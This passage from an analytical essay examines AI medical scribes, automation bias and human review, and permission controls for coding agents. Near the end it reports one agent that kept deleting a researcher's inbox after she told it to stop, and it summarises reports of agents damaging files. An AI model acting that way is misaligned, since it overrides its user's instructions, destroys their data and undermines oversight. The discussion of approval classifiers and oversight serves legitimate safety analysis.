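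The remaining cause is a change in how staff use the assistant. A doctor who has just started using it may jot down a few lines during each visit and compare them with the draft. After six months of good drafts, she stops taking notes, and the draft goes from a second record of the visit to the only one. If she reviews fifteen drafts at the end of the day, she may no longer remember which patient mentioned losing weight. A regulator would find this change hard to see because the software is the same.

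### What the Australian review found

In its 2025 report, the TGA warned that software proposing diagnoses or treatments was potentially being sold illegally. It then began reviewing scribes. Harradine's agency slides, *Software and AI compliance and reforms*, describe how officials identified suppliers, explained the rules to them and asked about their products in a voluntary survey.

The TGA identified about 100 suppliers and received 40 responses. It then concentrated on the 12 most widely used scribes, from companies including Heidi, Lyrebird and Microsoft, and had published its results by late October. Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026) reports that eight of the 12 had functions likely to make them medical devices, two needed further information, and two were unlikely to be devices. The article doesn't name the eight, so the finding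 can't be attributed to any particular company.

According to the TGA, companies originally designed and marketed many of these products for transcription, documentation and administrative tasks, and some suppliers may not have considered the device rules before. This fits role creep well, but it is weaker evidence of when the roles widened, since some products may have had clinical features from the start. Information Age wrote in 2025 that most scribes did not yet suggest diagnoses or treatments. That points to a change within about a year, but it was a journalist's summary, not a count of the same 12 products.

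The 12 scribes were the most popular, not a random sample, so two-thirds is a poor estimate for all 100 suppliers, though it may be a better guide to the tools doctors use. Most of these leading scribes probably had functions that needed a regulatory assessment. A product is not unsafe just because it is a medical device, and the result does not measure how good the scribes' advice was.

Tracey Duffy, who heads the TGA's product quality division, described the main concerns at a conference in Sydney in early August. The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026) quotes her as listing "scope creep", AI that influences clinicians' decisions, and a general lack of transparency and feedback from products in use. Suppliers also lacked controls to monitor foreseeable risks. She said that after 12 months of discussion, the agency was moving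 to compliance action against organisations whose scribes operated as medical devices without approval.

The TGA can start with warning letters and go as far as civil penalties and criminal prosecution. According to Harradine's slides, it will favour voluntary compliance and escalate if necessary. As of early December 2026, no case against a named scribe maker seems to be public. Duffy had said that action could follow over the next 12 months, so four months without a public case don't mean much yet. Some companies may also have removed features after a private conversation, a success that outsiders wouldn't see.

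Even vigorous enforcement would leave part of the problem unaddressed. The TGA regulates products, not clinical practice, so it has no direct authority over a department whose doctors have stopped keeping their own notes.

### Error reports and error rates

British authorities have less information about the scribes in use. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* reports a November 2025 search of websites, procurement portals and regulatory databases that found 118 products marketed as healthcare scribes. Only nine explicitly claimed to be class I medical devices, and the researchers could confirm only six of those on the MHRA's register. The other products weren't necessarily breaking the law, since a scribe's status depends on the purpose its maker states. But a hospital that can't confirm what kind of product it is buying will have trouble telling when later changes make it a different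 kind.

On 6 August 2026, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety in England, announced an investigation into the use of scribes in hospitals. HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026) quotes its reasons: adoption was accelerating although nobody fully understood the safety implications, national work had focused more on efficiency than on risk, and the routes for reporting AI incidents seemed too immature to give confidence that anyone was identifying new risks. Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026), a law firm's briefing, adds that the investigators will ask how scribes have harmed or might harm patients, and who people think is accountable for their safety. HSSIB expects to report in summer 2027.

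Some evidence supports HSSIB's doubt about incident reporting. The MHRA received only five reports about scribes in 12 months through its "yellow card" scheme, according to Patient Safety Learning, a British charity. These concerned wrongly captured information, failures to save files, and patients' consent. Experts had expected more, and said that many providers didn't know about the scheme or were too busy to use it. Five also seems too few to reflect how often scribes make errors. If one in 10,000 of Heidi's 175 million encounters worldwide had produced a note with a harmful mistake that nobody caught, that product alone would account for 17,500 such notes.

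The Healthwatch cases don't give an error rate either, because nobody knows how many notes were correct. The sample is also skewed, because patients were often the ones who noticed the errors. Patients see their letters and test results, but they rarely see their codes and can't see a prompt that the scribe failed to give. Errors from the later, more clinical functions would therefore be under-represented even if they were common.

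To measure a scribe's error rate, a hospital has to compare a sample of notes with recordings of the visits. The rate depends heavily on whether it is a share of sentences or of notes. Suppose 1% of the sentences in a scribe's notes are wrong, and a typical note has 30 sentences. If the errors fall at random, about 26% of notes contain at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰). A maker could truthfully advertise the scribe as 99% accurate, while a critic could truthfully say that about a quarter of its notes contain mistakes. Omissions need a separate count, as a share of the important facts people mentioned, because a count of wrong sentences misses them. Harm also needs its own measure, because a misspelt street name and a missing "not" each count as one error.

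Any such rate covers only the functions that the hospital tested, so the hospital has to measure again when an update adds another.

### Remedies for role creep

The usual remedy is to reassess the product whenever it changes. Like the MHRA, the TGA requires developers to check whether changes affect a scribe's intended purpose. If an update adds a therapeutic function, the developer must remove the function, stop supplying the product until the TGA has approved it, or qualify for an exemption that covers some decision support software.

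This works only if somebody notices that a change matters. The developer is in the best position to know, but it also has the most to lose if the change does matter, and Duffy complained that suppliers monitored their products poorly. The TGA also tells health professionals to look out for new functions, though a general practitioner can hardly inspect every update. Kobi Leins, an AI governance expert whom Information Age interviewed in 2025, proposed that independent experts review scribes whenever someone has "modified, connected, or repurposed" them, and that vendors have a duty to tell practitioners about changes. Her list is better than a rule about updates alone because it includes new connections, but it still wouldn't cover a doctor who gradually stops taking notes.

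A maker and a regulator can also agree on changes in advance. Their plan states which changes the maker may release without a new application, how it will test each one, and what result would stop the release. The FDA already accepts such plans for AI medical devices. For the assistant, a plan might permit a new speech model every three months if it omits no more symptoms than the old model on the same 500 recorded visits. Patients would get improvements sooner, and the regulator would not have to examine each one.

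Such plans suit improvements to an existing function better than new functions. They also need a regulator's agreement, and a scribe that starts out as an administrative tool has no regulator. Duffy said that any faster route to approval for AI products would depend on stronger monitoring after release, which was not yet in place. Plans made in advance also depend on that monitoring, because they replace some checks before release with checks afterwards.

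Hospitals can switch features off without waiting for a regulator. If an administrator disables suggested diagnoses for the whole clinic, a doctor in a hurry can't turn them on. A button that each doctor controls is a much weaker limit. In one of the TGA's examples, users can ask the scribe to regenerate a summary with "insights", so each user decides whether the limit applies. Even a central switch doesn't block everything, because an update may add a feature that is on by default, and disabling "insights" won't stop the model from writing "consider a chest X-ray" in the body of a summary.

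An audit of actual use examines what the scribe wrote and what staff did with it, so it can detect changes that nobody announced. But it detects them after the fact, and it changes nothing unless the hospital is prepared to act on the result. The remedies therefore cover different causes:

| Cause of role creep | Reassessment at each change | Plan agreed in advance | Switching features off | Audit of actual use |
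|---|---|---|---|---|
| An update adds a feature | Works if the maker recognises the feature as clinical | Works only for changes in the plan | Works if the hospital controls the switch | Detects it once staff use the feature |
| The model gives unasked advice | Misses it unless the tests look for it | Can require tests of each new model | Doesn't work | Detects it |
| Someone connects another system | Works if a connection counts as a change | Works only for connections in the plan | Works if the hospital can cut the connection | Detects it if logs show what the draft drew on |
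| Staff stop keeping their own record | Misses it | Misses it | Doesn't work | Detects it only if the audit covers staff too |

### What an audit must record

Most of the information in an ordinary quality check is of little use for detecting role creep. A hospital that counts errors in signed notes will not see the advice that doctors deleted, or the advice that they accepted and that happened to be right. To find out whether the role has widened, it needs to keep:

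- the version of the software, its settings and its connections on the day of each visit, so that staff can link a change in the notes to its cause;
- a recording or full transcript of the visit, with the patient's consent;
- the draft as the scribe produced it, as well as the note the doctor signed;
- the parts of the patient's record that the draft drew on;
- every code, prompt, diagnosis, treatment or order in the draft that nobody mentioned during the visit, whether or not it was correct;
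- what the doctor did with each of these additions.

It also needs the same figures from the first weeks of use. Without that baseline, an auditor who finds treatment advice in 8% of drafts can't tell whether the role has widened or was always wider than the contract specified. The second case would be a failure of premise A.

Suppose the hospital checks 200 drafts in the first month and finds unmentioned advice in 2 of them. A year later it checks another 200. An increase to 5 could easily be chance, but an increase to 16 is very unlikely to be, and would almost certainly mean the role has widened. At the error and catch rates assumed earlier, that rise from 1% to 8% of drafts would increase uncaught errors from about 3 to about 10 per 1,000 notes.

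Each check might take 20 minutes, so 200 drafts would take about 67 hours. A small clinic probably can't spare that much staff time every quarter, but it could reduce the work by using a language model to flag drafts that seem to contain additions. A person would still have to check some of the unflagged drafts, because otherwise the clinic would be relying entirely on one language model to detect what another had added.

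Dependence on the draft needs a different test because it can't be detected from the text. After a few visits, the hospital could ask each doctor to write three lines of her own before she opens the draft, and compare them with the recording. If her lines contain fewer of the important facts each year, she is losing the independent knowledge she needs to correct the scribe. The test is imperfect because a doctor who knows she will have to write the lines may listen more carefully than usual. Choosing the visits at random and telling her only after the patient has left would reduce that problem.

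## When advice in effect becomes the decision

A doctor who no longer keeps her own record of a visit still signs the note, so she formally decides what it says. Whether she decides in practice depends on premise D, that the person between the system and the outcome catches errors before they do harm.

People can fail at this in opposite ways. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or miss what it doesn't flag, because one hasn't checked for oneself. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which a professional follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which she fails to act because the software didn't prompt her. The doctor makes an error of commission if she ignores the man's weight loss because the hospital's assistant attributed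 his cough to his blood-pressure tablets, and an error of omission if she orders no X-ray because no prompt appeared.

*Alert fatigue* is the habit of dismissing warnings without considering them, which people develop when most of the warnings they see are false or trivial. Someone with alert fatigue ignores correct advice too.

Both failures can leave a person in charge in name only. Under automation bias, the software in effect makes the decision and the person signs it. Under alert fatigue, the person does make the decision, but she dismisses the warning without considering it, and her click is recorded as a judgement. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) describes a "veneer of human oversight" that results when systems include people as a formality but aren't designed to respect their judgement.

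### Physicians who received flawed advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested whether physicians would notice bad advice from a language model. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Between June and August 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ordinary medical sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unchanged for half of the physicians and inserted errors into three of the six for the other half.

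About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Three assessors scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%; after statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

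These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the flawed group also received three correct ones. If the errors hurt performance only on the cases that contained them, a 14-point gap across six cases means a gap of about 28 points on the three flawed cases.

The course didn't fully protect the physicians. The trial can't show whether it helped at all, because every participant had taken it and there was no untrained group for comparison.

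The trial also compared bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so part of the difference between the groups reflects the benefit of good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered their diagnostic accuracy significantly below what they achieved without AI.

### From mammograms to cited sources

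*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known experiment of this kind. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

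The researchers chose the suggestions instead of using an AI product, and most real deployments don't go straight from no errors to an error rate of 30%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that expertise can fail to protect people than of how often this happens in a clinic.

Later work mostly supports the idea that experience helps. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation in breast imaging, found that more advanced training had a strong protective effect, but it involved only about 20 residents and used written descriptions instead of images.

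The problem may not be specific to machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made readers less accurate under either label. In *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021) imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who has heard that her new chest-pain software is more accurate than the average cardiologist. Overruling it may feel to her like overruling a senior colleague on the phone. They argue that it would often be unfair to call her negligent for following the software, since the hospital told her to trust it and gave her little time to do otherwise.

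Reviewers sometimes do much better than the mammography figures suggest. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of heart tracings that software misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases and presumably rejected it in the rest. The error still led to unnecessary drugs in a tenth of cases.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries multiple-choice questions about skin disease. Each physician answered a question alone, then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources, rated whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. The advice raised average accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

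The published counts also give a catch rate of 34%. The model was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of those. In 48 of the 92, the physician had been right before seeing the model's answer, and she stayed right in 31. In the other 44, she had been wrong too, and none of those decisions ended up right, which suggests that reviewers are unlikely to correct mistakes they would have made themselves.

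### Doctors who review drafted messages

Drafts of letters and messages are closer to what the hospital's assistant produces. Many US clinics let patients message their doctor through an online portal, and some now use a language model to draft the replies. In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors would correct such drafts (summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). Twenty primary care doctors each received 18 patient messages with drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The researchers checked whether each doctor removed the errors before "sending" the replies.

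On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts. Each of the four was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Yet 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use.

According to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts without any edits. Since 13 to 15 doctors failed to fix each error, roughly three in ten must have edited the draft but left the error in place. A hospital that treats an edited draft as a reviewed one would overestimate its catch rate. In the clinic from the earlier example, with 20 harmful errors per 1,000 drafts, doctors who caught one-third of the errors would miss 13, compared with 2 if they caught the 90% that the hospital might have hoped for.

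The simulation may overstate or understate how often doctors miss errors. The doctors didn't know these patients and a mistake would hurt nobody, so they may have read less carefully than usual. But more than a fifth of the drafts contained a planted error, and a doctor who sees one error in every few hundred drafts has less reason to stay alert.

In a study by Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, 7% of the messages drafted by GPT-4 would have been unsafe to send unedited. If doctors missed two-thirds of those, about 47 unsafe messages would reach patients for every 1,000 drafted. GPT-4 is several generations old, and current models probably make fewer such errors. That would reduce the number of unsafe messages sent, but it would not make doctors check the drafts more carefully.

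Clinicians don't accept every AI-drafted reply to a patient. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at a large New York health system for most of a year and found that they used only 19.4% of the drafts. The software drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that received no response, so staff had to get past a lot of useless text. The low figure shows that staff were selective, but a doctor who rejects four drafts for bad wording can still send a fifth that contains a wrong dose.

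### Warnings that people ignore

A prescribing alert appears when a doctor orders a drug that might harm the patient, for example by interacting with another drug. The doctor can usually override the alert with a click, though some alerts block the order. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found that doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts.

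A high override rate is not in itself a failure, since many alerts are wrong. The same review found that 29.4% to 100% of overrides were appropriate, depending on the study. At one large teaching hospital, described in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, doctors overrode 88.2% of about 38,400 alerts for "very severe" interactions, but pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of them. One pair of blood-thinning drugs accounted for half of all alerts.

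Other hospitals have less reason to be reassured. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had already removed many unimportant alerts. Doctors there accepted 40% of the warnings. Reviewers judged 68.2% of a sample of overrides appropriate. The rest, nearly a third, put patients at risk of harm such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. The sample came from the 62 providers who overrode most often, so it doesn't represent all providers. If the same share applied generally, doctors would accept 40 of every 100 alerts, rightly override 41 and wrongly override 19. Even with many unimportant alerts removed, they would be ignoring about a third of the warnings that mattered.

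### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Independent tests were disappointing. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review, cites a validation across 38,455 hospital stays in which the model identified only 33% of patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. The model's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, was 0.63. Random guessing would score 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 at other sites.

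Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on about 227,000 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version was better at every site, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. To compare sites fairly, they set the threshold at each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Of the patients the new version flagged, 13% to 26% had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version.

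For a nurse on a ward, whether an alert needs action now matters more than the patient's eventual diagnosis. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduced the number of alerts, but most of those that remained were still false.

A nurse who has checked 24 healthy patients has good reason to expect that the 25th is healthy too. Her doubts are usually right, but they are dangerous when the patient does have sepsis. Relying on the model can also lead to errors of omission. At the threshold Wong and colleagues used, it gave no timely warning for 40% of the sepsis cases they analysed. They also had to exclude between 10% and 30% of sepsis patients at each site, mostly because the model can't score people reliably in their first hour without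 a blood count. Staff who wait for an alert would respond late to all of these patients. The study shows that the conditions for both failures exist, but Wong and colleagues didn't measure how often staff ignored alerts or waited for them.

Hospitals can estimate this burden before exposing staff to it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version at nine hospitals for nearly six months with its scores hidden from clinicians. At one threshold, the model found 82.4% of sepsis cases, and staff would have had to evaluate about nine patients for each true case. Hospitals also don't all switch to a better model at once. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations used the second version, while more than 100 still used the first.

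### The SCHUFA judgment

If people nearly always follow a score, the organisation that produces it might be making the decision. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), considered this question in December 2023. SCHUFA is a private German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the score to banks. A bank refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving her score. OQ went to court when the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA.

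The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, the credit agency SCHUFA only supplied a score, and the bank chose whether to lend. The Court of Justice of the European Union nevertheless held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to grant, refuse or end a contract.

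The court relied on what banks did with the scores. As Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains, a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases, so it didn't matter that bank staff might have been involved. The court also worried about a gap in protection, which Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR* describes. If the bank alone counted as the decision-maker, an applicant could demand an explanation only from the bank, which generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

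The judgment did not ban credit scores. According to the law firm Michalsons, the GDPR allows automated decisions under certain conditions, and the CJEU sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption applied. The CJEU also did not specify what percentage of cases counts as drawing strongly on a score.

### A test of who decides

The court's reasoning suggests a practical test. Advice is in effect the decision if changing only the advice would usually change the outcome.

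Suppose an emergency department uses software to score how urgently each arriving patient needs care, and a nurse then decides who sees a doctor first. The obvious measure of the nurse's role, how often she agrees with the score, can mislead. Imagine that at each of two hospitals, the software scores 1,000 patients and gets 50 of them wrong. Nurses at both hospitals change 40 scores, so they agree with the software 96% of the time. At the first hospital, all 40 changes correct a wrong score, so the nurses catch 80% of the errors. At the second, only 5 changes do, so the nurses catch 10% of the errors, and the other 35 changes make a correct score wrong. The nurses at the first hospital are making decisions, whereas those at the second let 45 of the 50 wrong scores stand.

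The hospital could test whether the score or the nurse is determining the outcome by writing 100 realistic cases and showing each to two groups of nurses, one with a high urgency score and one with a low score. If 90% of nurses send the patient straight to a doctor when the score is high and only 15% do so when it is low, the score is determining the outcome for most patients. If the shares are 60% and 50%, the nurses are mostly deciding for themselves. The hospital should test this separately for patients who look well and patients who look ill, since the score might determine who can wait but have little influence on who is rushed in. In the SCHUFA case, too, the score was decisive when it was low.

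This test is stricter than the court's, which relied on the pattern of outcomes. A rejected applicant can't run an experiment on a bank, so a legal rule that required one would protect very few people. A hospital can run the experiment, and it also learns its catch rate by doing so.

The nurse's working conditions also matter. Official guidance on the GDPR, which Holm and colleagues quote, covers decisions about access to health services and requires meaningful human involvement. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A nurse who has 90 seconds per patient and must justify every change to a manager would struggle to meet that standard, even if she were willing to disagree. A court might still treat triage differently from lending, because a nurse can see that a patient is grey and sweating, while a bank clerk may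 have little information besides the score.

### Remedies for weak review

In trials, showing the reasons for a recommendation has not reliably improved review, though many designers try it and American regulators rely on it when they exempt software whose basis a doctor can review. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the harm. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that, in the wider research, explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. A doctor could easily check a sentence in a note that links to the matching moment in the recording, but to check a fluent paragraph on why the cough isn't cancer, the doctor would have to do the diagnosis again.

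In the study by Chanda and colleagues, sources seemed to help physicians correct their mistakes but also to make them abandon correct answers. Physicians who had been wrong adopted the model's correct answer 76.9% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% of the time if they didn't. When the model was wrong, physicians who had been right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they did. The groups are small, and because the physicians themselves judged which answers had support, the cases with and without it may have differed in other ways, such as difficulty. Still, reviewers seem least likely to catch a wrong answer when it comes with a convincing source.

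Having the person judge first has better support. *Trusting the Tool* lists it among the methods that reduce over-reliance, and it needn't take longer. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists took about the same time with each of two ways of combining their own judgement with an AI's, but their accuracy improved only marginally because they relied too much on wrong advice. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues also answered first, and still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the model's output wrongly contradicted it. Judging first may also make people less willing to correct their own mistakes, so following advice less often doesn't necessarily mean catching more errors.

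Another reason to have people practise without help is that they may lose skill when they rely on it. Van Zyl describes a study of endoscopists, doctors who look for growths in the bowel with a camera. After a period of using AI assistance, they found a precancerous growth in 22% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28% before. If reviewers lose skill in this way, a catch rate measured in the first month will overstate their catch rate a year later. For the hospital's assistant, judging first would mean writing a few lines before opening each draft, which would use up some of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

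A hospital could also test its doctors by planting errors, for example by inserting five false statements a month into each doctor's drafts. It would remove any that the doctor missed before the note was filed, and tell her which ones they were. The hospital would then have a measured catch rate instead of a guess. It is unclear whether this would also make doctors more careful. The experiments with flawed diagnoses, mammograms and portal messages all planted errors to measure attention, but none compared reviewers who regularly face planted errors with reviewers who don't. Doctors might also learn to spot the planted kind of error and miss others.

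The natural remedy for ignored warnings is to give fewer of them. The acceptance rate was 40% at the practices near Harvard that had screened their alerts, and about 12% at the teaching hospital with the 38,400 severe alerts. The two differ in too many ways for this to prove that screening worked, but a hospital where half of the alerts concern one pair of drugs could start with those. Removing false alerts is much better than simply reducing the number of alerts, because a hospital that raises the threshold on a sepsis model will have fewer interruptions but also miss more sepsis.

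Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that adapting a model to how each physician writes improved accuracy by 33% and reduced editing by 26%. This lowers the error rate, but doctors may also catch a smaller share of the remaining errors if they get used to drafts that sound like their own writing.

### When imperfect review beats no review

A defender of supporting roles can accept all this evidence and still argue, more modestly, that a reviewer who catches a third of the errors is better than no reviewer. In the clinic, that reviewer would stop about 7 harmful errors per 1,000 drafts.

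That is right if she does no damage of her own. A reviewer can also turn correct outputs into wrong ones, like the nurses at the second hospital, who left 80 patients with a wrong score when the software alone would have left 50. Review reduces errors only if

error rate × catch rate > (1 − error rate) × spoiling rate

where the spoiling rate is the share of the system's correct outputs that end up wrong after review. With 20 errors in 1,000 drafts and a catch rate of one-third, the doctor comes out ahead as long as she spoils fewer than 7 of the 980 good drafts. For consultation notes this seems easy, since she was in the room and the assistant has only a transcript.

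In diagnosis, improving on a model's advice can be much harder. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the model alone was right in 87.5% of decisions, and the physicians who used it were right in 82.6%. They avoided 31 of its 92 errors but gave wrong answers in 67 of the 644 decisions it got right, mostly because they kept their own answer. They made 128 errors in total, compared with 92 if they had always copied the model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a similar result from an earlier trial with 50 physicians. Access to a language model raised their median score by only two points, from 74% to 76%, while the model alone scored 16 points above the physicians without it.

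These were written questions, and somebody had already picked out the relevant facts. A doctor with a real patient can notice things that nobody typed in, and the errors she catches may be the most dangerous ones, which a simple count doesn't show. But the inequality gets harder to satisfy as models improve. If the assistant made only 2 harmful errors per 1,000 drafts, a doctor who caught a third of them would correct fewer than one on average, so spoiling just one of the other 998 drafts would do more harm than good.

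If a hospital would not use the system at all without a reviewer, the fair comparison is with doctors working alone. By that measure, the model helped the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study. Their error rate fell from 29.2% to 17.4%, even though they missed two-thirds of the model's mistakes, because the model was wrong less often than they were alone. A reviewer who follows nearly all advice gains nothing from a system that is wrong as often as she is, and makes more errors if it is wrong more often.

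## Agents that must ask permission before acting

An agent's action, such as deleting a file or ordering a blood test, takes effect at once, unlike a drafted note, so makers of agents often require a person's approval first. The agent proposes an action, a prompt appears on the screen, and nothing happens until the person agrees. Such an agent is no longer strictly in a supporting role, but its safety still depends on premise D.

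Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's computer. Programmers adopted agents early, and the companies that sell them can count how often users approve or refuse permission requests, or turn them off.

### From proposed command to approval

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to tidy up a project by removing old test files. The work goes round a loop:

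1. The language model reads the request and writes a command that would delete a folder.
2. The program that runs the model compares the command with its permission rules. Some actions, such as reading a file, usually need no approval.
3. If no rule covers the command, the program pauses and shows it to the developer.
4. The developer allows it once, allows it and tells the program to stop asking about commands of that kind, or refuses.
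5. The program runs an approved command and passes the result to the model, which picks the next action. After a refusal, the model has to try something else or ask what the developer wants.

The program enforces the pause, so the model can't skip it the way it might ignore an instruction. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who relied on an instruction for her agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and continued when she told it to stop.

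The prompt shows a command, though, not what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of "python3 setup.py". A developer who approves this routine-looking command approves whatever the script contains. Uninformative prompts were a factor in 31 of the reports.

Standing rules let an agent take some actions without asking each time. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a user can approve a single action or all actions of that type for the rest of the session. These rules are easy to make too broad. If a developer allows every command that begins with "python", the agent can write and run a Python program that deletes files or sends data anywhere.

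In an automatic mode, a second AI model replaces the person who approves actions. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a version called "auto mode". According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without any check, while most other actions go to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks them. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. It first makes a quick yes-or-no check, then reasons at length only about actions that fail. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for permission.

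OpenAI has a similar feature for Codex, which normally works inside a sandbox, an isolated space that restricts which files and networks it can reach. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, turning the feature on leaves the sandbox and the approval policy unchanged and affects only who reviews requests to go beyond them. In the terms used here, the agent's autonomy rises while its permissions stay the same.

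### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) describes how people supervised agents before auto mode existed. At that time, Claude Code asked for approval by default, but users could turn off all the prompts. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between one instruction and the agent's next stop. Anthropic concludes that people keep overseeing the agent as they gain experience, but move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

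This is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that anyone was preventing harm. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%). Danger does not appear among the common reasons. Interruptions also come too late for actions that take a fraction of a second, so a developer can stop an agent partway through a wrong design but probably can't stop a deletion. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust the agent from the start than those who gave up after ten.

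Anthropic also examined 998,481 individual actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions. About 8,000 actions (0.8%) looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement was lower for the most complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest (87%).

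The 73% figure is probably too high, because Claude did the classifying and staff who checked its work found that it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Anthropic also couldn't tell real actions from tests, or see any review that took place in a customer's own systems. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can test results and often undo them, so a hospital can't assume that only 0.8% of its assistant's actions would be irreversible.

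### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) supports that change with more data, reporting that users approved 97% of permission prompts. The company infers that many users were clicking through by reflex. This condition, known as approval fatigue, resembles the alert fatigue of doctors who override warnings, except that users habitually approve the prompts instead of dismissing them.

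The inference may be right, but the approval rate can't establish it, just as the nurses' 96% agreement with the urgency scores couldn't show how many errors they caught. If one of 1,000 commands is dangerous, a developer who refuses it and 29 harmless ones has the same 97% approval rate as a developer who refuses 30 at random.

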